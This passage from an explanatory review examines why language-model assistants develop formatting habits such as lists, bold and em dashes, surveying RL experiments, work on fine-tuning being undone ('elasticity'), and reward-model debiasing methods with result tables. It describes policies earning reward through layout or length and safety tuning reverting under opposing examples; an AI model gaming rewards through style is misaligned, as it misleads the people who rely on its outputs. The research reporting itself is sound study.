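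A model with 150 million parameters that had learned all three formats was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM programs before it had finished its first pass through the problems. Models didn't always settle on the format they used most at the start, or on the most accurate one. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and settled on TinyGSM. Another, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, began with a similar mixture, and its TinyGSM solutions were still right more often, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the other model.

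This is hard to reconcile with the idealised theory, in which a right-or-wrong reward keeps the starting mixture, weighted by how often each format succeeds. To go from 28% against 62% to 95% against 5%, TinyGSM solutions would have to be right about 42 times as often as those in the other format. But they were less accurate, so their share should have fallen. Real training probably has a feedback loop that the formula for the optimum leaves out. When a format produces some right answers, it becomes more likely on every problem, so it supplies more of the next batch of right answers.

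Reinforcement learning can evidently change how often a formatting feature appears even when the reward doesn't measure it. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the opening comment in its programs, and during PPO it settled on one. Python treats the two alike, so the choice couldn't have made an answer right or wrong, though one kind may have tended to accompany better programs.

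With a KL penalty ten times stronger, the 150-million-parameter model kept some of its ordinary-language solutions and reached about the same accuracy. Model size mattered more than the strength of the penalty. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language, in one case even though it had been the rarest format at the start and TinyGSM had been more accurate. A small model's behavior is therefore a poor basis for predicting which format a large assistant will keep.

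The researchers also tried a method that resembles the data loop in the goblin case. They had the model write 64 solutions to each problem, then fine-tuned the original base model on the correct ones, sometimes for several rounds. This produced only a mild shift towards one format. Zhao and colleagues think this is because each round started from the base model. Reusing a model's answers may entrench a habit less when the developer starts again from a base model than when training continues from the latest version.

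These results suggest that verifiable-reward training will preserve the habit in an assistant that already formats nearly everything, since the training has almost no alternative to amplify. An assistant that formats half its answers could move either way. But a program and a paragraph are different ways of solving a problem, and the choice between them affects accuracy far more than bold type would. Zhao and colleagues also used very small models with no preference training and tested them only on mathematics, so their results don't show whether a format that becomes dominant on mathematics problems would carry over to ordinary conversation.

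### How fast opposing examples undo tuning

The main evidence against lasting habits comes from work on safety. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuning changes a model only shallowly and that further tuning tends to return it to its pretraining behaviour. They call this "elasticity".

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing data, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. If the pretraining data is k times as large as the tuning data, they derive that further training on a small third dataset worsens compression of the tuning data about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. However, the derivation assumes the model learned all three datasets together. In practice the order matters,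 and a recent stage can affect the model more than its size would suggest.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B to continue film reviews positively, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. The models trained on more positive examples were more positive at first, but their positivity fell faster before levelling off. The pattern was similar for safe and unsafe answers. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the early decline was faster in the larger models.

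Ji and colleagues also saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each on another's answers. Training a later model on an earlier model's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which they take to mean that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two directions use different texts, and some texts are easier to predict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on their paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment*, and argues that some individual examples trigger the reversion much more than others.

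If formatting behaves like sentiment, a modest number of plain-prose examples could remove much of a list habit, even if long preference training produced it. But Ji and colleagues trained on the opposite of the behaviour they were measuring, so their results provide little evidence about how later training on mathematics or coding would affect a list habit. A model that drifted back towards its pretraining data would not necessarily write plain prose, because that data also contains plenty of Markdown.

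The goblin case and the film-review experiment are compatible. While the creature words multiplied, a reward kept encouraging them and nobody at OpenAI was training against them, whereas every later example in the film-review experiment worked against the earlier habit. The theory conflicts more sharply with the results of training unrelated to the feature. It predicts no change, but the retrained reward model and the models in *Echo Chamber* both changed considerably, and not always in a predictable direction. It is therefore reasonable to expect a habit to survive unrelated training if it is already nearly universal, but that prediction is little better than a guess for a habit that appears in half of a model's answers.

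One habit can also grow in a company's models while another fades. Mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models multiplied between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, but Freeburg counted far fewer em dashes in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4.1, perhaps because OpenAI deliberately removed them.

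## Attempts to remove the habit

If the reward causes a formatting habit, training on a corrected reward should not produce it, so each remedy also tests the RLHF explanation. The results are easy to misread because, according to the rule for the odds, a reward that ignores format leaves a policy formatting as often as it did before. A successful correction would therefore stop the habit from growing, but even a perfect one would not make a model that already formats heavily write plain prose. A reward that penalises formatting could do that, but it would work on a habit from any source, including web text, so its success would reveal little about the cause.

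A failed remedy doesn't rule out the reward as the cause of the habit, because the remedy may not have changed the reward. To learn about the cause, researchers have to measure both the reward model's format preferences and the formatting of a policy trained on its scores, but most have measured only the reward model's preferences.

### Separate scores for quality and format

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for format. They adapted the design from ODIN, a 2024 method for separating length from quality. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer won, so the format score can account for wins that format explains. An added penalty keeps the scores apart:

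penalty = |correlation of quality score with format count| − correlation of format score with format count

The format count is the number of bold words or list items in an answer. The penalty is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with this count and the format score follows it exactly. After training, a developer would use only the quality score.

The paper states the opposite, that the evaluation used only the score its formula ties to format. This is almost certainly a slip. A score that rises with the number of bold words would favour the bold version nearly every time and would be poor at recognising good answers, and the published results show neither problem. Accuracy in the table is the plain average of four categories of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, after the researchers removed the pairs in which only one answer had the format.

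| Training method | Preferred bold | Preferred lists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Two scores, corrected for bold | 54.5% | not given | 85.6% |
| Two scores, corrected for both | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
| All pairs with bold or lists deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |

The correction for bold needed some care because bold is rare. Zhang and colleagues report that under 2% of answers contain it, so a batch of 128 preferred answers would include only about two. A correlation based on so few answers is unstable, and the basic version of the method cut accuracy to 76.1%. The researchers solved this by grouping the pairs with formatted answers and skipping the penalty for batches that had none.

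Deleting formatted pairs removed the bias equally well but discarded 57% of the data. Accuracy was also lower, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller dataset. This is plausible, but the formatted pairs may also have been unusually informative. Deleting 57% of pairs at random would have shown which explanation is right.

They then used the corrected reward model to rank eight chat models by their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth, so the correction changes judgements of ordinary answers as well as artificial pairs. Its effect on training is uncertain, because the main experiments did not use it to train a policy, and in their earlier training experiment even the reward model trained on filtered data made a policy format more.

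### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues added new preference pairs and left the training formula unchanged. They found pairs in the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a given feature, such as a list, and had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answer to include it. They then mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and trained existing reward models on the mix.

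The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average across the five features, and their accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models already preferred structure about as often as people did. The method makes overcorrection likely, because only the losing answer in each new pair has the feature, which teaches the reward model to dislike the feature instead of ignoring it. Zhang and colleagues had used the same procedure in reverse, creating biases in favour of bold and lists with a few hundred one-sided pairs. The increase is small, at about five pairs in 100, but it is in the expected direction.

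This remedy suits features that people dislike but reward models score highly, such as needless jargon. For lists, a developer would need pairs in which the list is preferred for some requests and rejected for others. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no policies, so their results don't show whether an assistant would use fewer lists after this correction.

### Hiding the format from the reward model

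A reward can depend on the number of bold phrases without correlating with it, for instance by rising for the first three phrases and falling after that. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore penalise mutual information, which measures any kind of statistical dependence. It is zero only if knowing which answer the reward model chose doesn't help predict which answer has the unwanted feature.

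Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so the method estimates it with a small classifier. The classifier takes the difference between the reward model's internal activity for the two answers and predicts, for example, which answer is longer. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier's predictions match the true labels no better than they match labels from other pairs. If the classifier can't detect the feature, the final score can't depend on it.

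Li and colleagues tested for format bias on UltraFeedback with added pairs that favoured bold and lists. Their reward model scored the response with bold higher in 51.2% of pairs and the one with lists higher in 52.0%, and its average RewardBench accuracy was 88.7%. On those figures, their method removed the bias about as well as the two-score method and was three points more accurate.

However, the comparison is unreliable. All 18 figures for the three rival methods match those of Zhang and colleagues to the decimal place, including the 89.0% and 92.5% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues say they used Llama 3.1 8B, while Zhang and colleagues used the older Llama 3 8B. Different starting models would not produce 18 identical results, so the figures were apparently copied. The newer starting model could therefore account for the extra accuracy. The win rates near 50% are still good evidence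 that the method removes the reward model's preference.

Li and colleagues then trained policies with PPO for length, but not for bold or lists. Answers from the Llama 3.1 policy averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline, and won 54.3% of comparisons against it. They also found that a reward model can favour long answers even when the preferred answers in its training data are shorter on average. In their Skywork training data, preferred texts averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, yet an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length. Their correction lowered it only to 0.47.

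### Editing a finished reward model

Both training corrections and new data require another training run. Fein and colleagues instead edit a finished reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents an answer as a long vector of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these vectors for wordy correct answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. With p as that direction, scaled to length one, the correction is

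corrected h = h − (h · p) p

The method removes the part of the vector that points along p, so that part can no longer affect the score. It needs only a modest number of labelled examples and works on biases in either direction. In the old DeBERTa model, which scored long answers higher, the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a newer Skywork model that had penalised padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The average accuracy of the five reward models fell by less than a point.

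Fein and colleagues also had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The average correlation between reward and length among those answers fell from 0.10 to 0.04. They did not train any policies or try the method on lists or bold. It might well work for bold, since asterisks are easy to detect and researchers already have matched pairs for calculating a direction.

Stock phrasing looks harder to remove. Fein and colleagues classify the rewards for particular models' writing styles and for agreeing with the user as too entangled with other signals for a single direction to capture. Removing the direction for agreement made the reward models less likely to favour responses that endorsed a user's wrong answer, but also less likely to favour those that endorsed a right one. A correction for polished phrasing could similarly penalise clear writing.

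*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a related edit that replaces the activity of selected neurons with its median value. The researchers selected neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold, or words shared with the prompt. They edited fewer than 2% of neurons, mostly in the early layers, where a reward model probably processes simple features of the text. Their method does not target lists, but they trained policies and counted the bold markers in the policies' answers.

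### Bold in the trained policies

All the policies in that experiment started from Gemma 2 9B, which used about seven bold phrases per answer, assuming the usual two markers per phrase. The two reward models were FsfairX and a 2-billion-parameter version of GRM. A reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and DPO training used the best and worst answers as a pair. The researchers compared their edit with a simple penalty of 0.001 points per character.

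| Reward behind the training | Preferred answer had more bold | Characters per answer | Bold markers per answer | Bold markers per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1,323 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| GRM | 65.3% | 1,538 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| GRM, neurons replaced | 65.0% | 1,511 | 20.1 | 13.3 |
| GRM, length penalty | 55.4% | 1,194 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| FsfairX | 67.1% | 1,612 | 18.6 | 11.6 |
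| FsfairX, neurons replaced | 68.3% | 1,611 | 18.4 | 11.4 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 59.3% | 1,346 | 15.3 | 11.3 |

The neuron edit prevented only about a sixth of the increase in bold text under GRM and even less under FsfairX. This small effect is not evidence against the RLHF explanation, because the edit barely changed the labels. After the edit, GRM still preferred the answer with more bold text in 65% of the pairs that differed in bold.

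The tuning data may explain this weakness. The researchers used 500 pairs from RewardBench to choose how many neurons to replace. Zhang and colleagues found that RewardBench has very few pairs in which only one answer uses bold, so a setting that left the bold bias intact would have scored almost as well as one that removed it. For GRM, the researchers replaced 100 neurons linked to bold and 10,000 linked to length.

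The effect of the length penalty depended on the reward model. Under FsfairX, bold had grown roughly in proportion to length, and the penalty prevented about nine tenths of the increase in bold. Under GRM, the penalty made answers shorter than the starting model's, but they still had 23% more bold markers. Longer answers can't explain that increase, so GRM probably rewarded bold itself or something else that tends to accompany it. The same habit can evidently grow for different reasons under different reward models, so penalizing length will fix only some cases.

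Under GRM, the policies also used more bold when the labels favoured it more. A third correction estimates the effect of length on reward and subtracts it. With this correction, 63.5% of the labels still favoured the answer with more bold, and the policy used 20.0 markers. Both figures fall between those for the length penalty and the neuron edit. The RLHF explanation predicts this pattern, although the corrections also changed length and other qualities.

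The differences are modest, and the researchers give no margins of error. The test questions came from MT-Bench, which has only 80, and Gemma already used bold in most answers before this training. A stronger experiment would start from a model that rarely uses bold and compare an ordinary reward model with one whose bold preference is close to zero, such as the two-score reward model. The matched policies that Liu and colleagues trained for BiasReducer don't isolate the effect of bold, because their edit covered several biases at once.

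### Gains on Hard, losses on Easy

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) keep the original preference pairs but change how much weight each one gets. They train a reward model on the Skywork collection and sample many slightly altered copies of it. For each copy, they record how well it predicts every training pair and how well it does on RM-Bench, the benchmark that tests whether reward models favor correctness over style. If the copies that predict a pair well also do well on RM-Bench's Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve the reward model's score on that split. They use these results to calculate a weight for every pair, then train the reward model again.

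The weights are meant to raise accuracy on Hard, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and lower it on Easy, where the right answer is the more elaborate one. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both. The table compares this method with two of the corrections described above, using accuracies from the two papers.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
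|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighting, simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighting, detailed target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Neurons replaced | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| GRM | Length effect subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
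| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length effect subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

With the simple target, reweighting raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points and lowered it on Easy by 14.0. The reward model relied less on style, but it became no better at recognising correct answers. The detailed target, which treats subjects such as chat and code separately, gave a smaller gain on Hard and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. It lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simple target.

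Wang and colleagues describe their gain on Hard as comparable to the best published gain for a rival method, SteerRM, which was 13.2 points. But a gain on Hard means little by itself. Subtracting the effect of length raised FsfairX's score by 30 points, but FsfairX then did better on Hard than on Easy, so its bias had reversed. In GRM, the same correction made the three scores nearly equal. The reweighting and the judgement of its success both depend on RM-Bench, so the method might look better than it would on unfamiliar data.

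The weights seem to describe the data and not just one model. Weights calculated with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma also reduced the bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions and, to a lesser extent, in a Llama model. The weights can also help explain side effects. The simple target had made the reward model worse at recognising when it should answer a sensitive question, and Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to a small class of training pairs. However, their results concern reward models, and the Hard split combines length with Markdown, so they can't show whether a policy would write fewer lists.

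### How much correction is enough

A 50% win rate counts as success for several of these methods, but it is the right target only if readers don't care about the format. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, people preferred the more structured version about 90% of the time. If people felt the same about lists in general, a reward model with no bias for or against lists would match their choices in only about half of all pairs, so it would pass Zhang and colleagues' test but fail Bharadwaj and colleagues'.

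The two standards serve different purposes. A developer who wants to reproduce readers' choices should keep a preference for structure where readers have one, but should remove it if the goal is to stop a policy from earning reward through layout alone. For an everyday assistant, the preference should ideally depend on the request, favoring structure in installation steps and penalizing it in a letter of condolence. A correction that changes the reward by the same amount everywhere can't achieve this.

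Overcorrection can also create new faults. Fein and colleagues found that some recent reward models penalise correct solutions for being wordy. Even very large, carefully selected datasets don't solve the problem. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of one leading series of reward models selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, partly to make the models robust to length and formatting. In the Gemma experiment, penalising length under GRM raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. Developers who check only the feature they are correcting would miss such a change.

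### Instructions instead of retraining

Developers can also tell an assistant how to write after training it. In November 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would now obey users who asked it, in their custom instructions, not to use em dashes. Custom instructions are standing requests that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. The announcement gave other users no reason to expect fewer em dashes.

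In Freeburg's tests a few months later, GPT-5.4 used far fewer dashes than GPT-4.1 even without an instruction to avoid them. Better instruction-following can't explain that, so OpenAI must have changed something else between the two models. Claude Opus 4.6 used almost no dashes when given the instruction, but the habit returned without it.

Companies also give their own assistants standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. In its published prompt for Claude 4, from May 2025, Anthropic told the model not to use bullet points in reports, documents or explanations unless the user asked for a list. In its prompting guide for GPT-5, from August 2025, OpenAI warned developers that the model might follow Markdown instructions less reliably in a long conversation, and recommended repeating them every three to five user messages. Both documents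 are more than a year old, and newer models may need different prompts.

An instruction changes a model's input but not its weights. A model might use lists in 80% of its answers by default and in 2% when the prompt forbids them, and deleting the instruction would return the rate to 80%. OpenAI's instruction against creature words in Codex worked this way, although the company also changed the training of later models.

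Formatting habits in consumer products are hard to study from outside the company. If ChatGPT or Claude starts using fewer lists, the developer may have retrained the model or only edited its system prompt. Researchers can sometimes tell which by testing the model through an API without the consumer prompt. If the lists return, the system prompt was only suppressing the habit. Otherwise, training has probably changed the default, but the change could have come from a corrected reward, new example answers or deliberate character training.

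A developer can instruct a model to write plainly, collect its answers, and use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the instruction removed. The next version would then learn to write plainly by default. This would change the habit but would not identify its original cause, because imitation can suppress a habit whether it came from preference training or from web pages.
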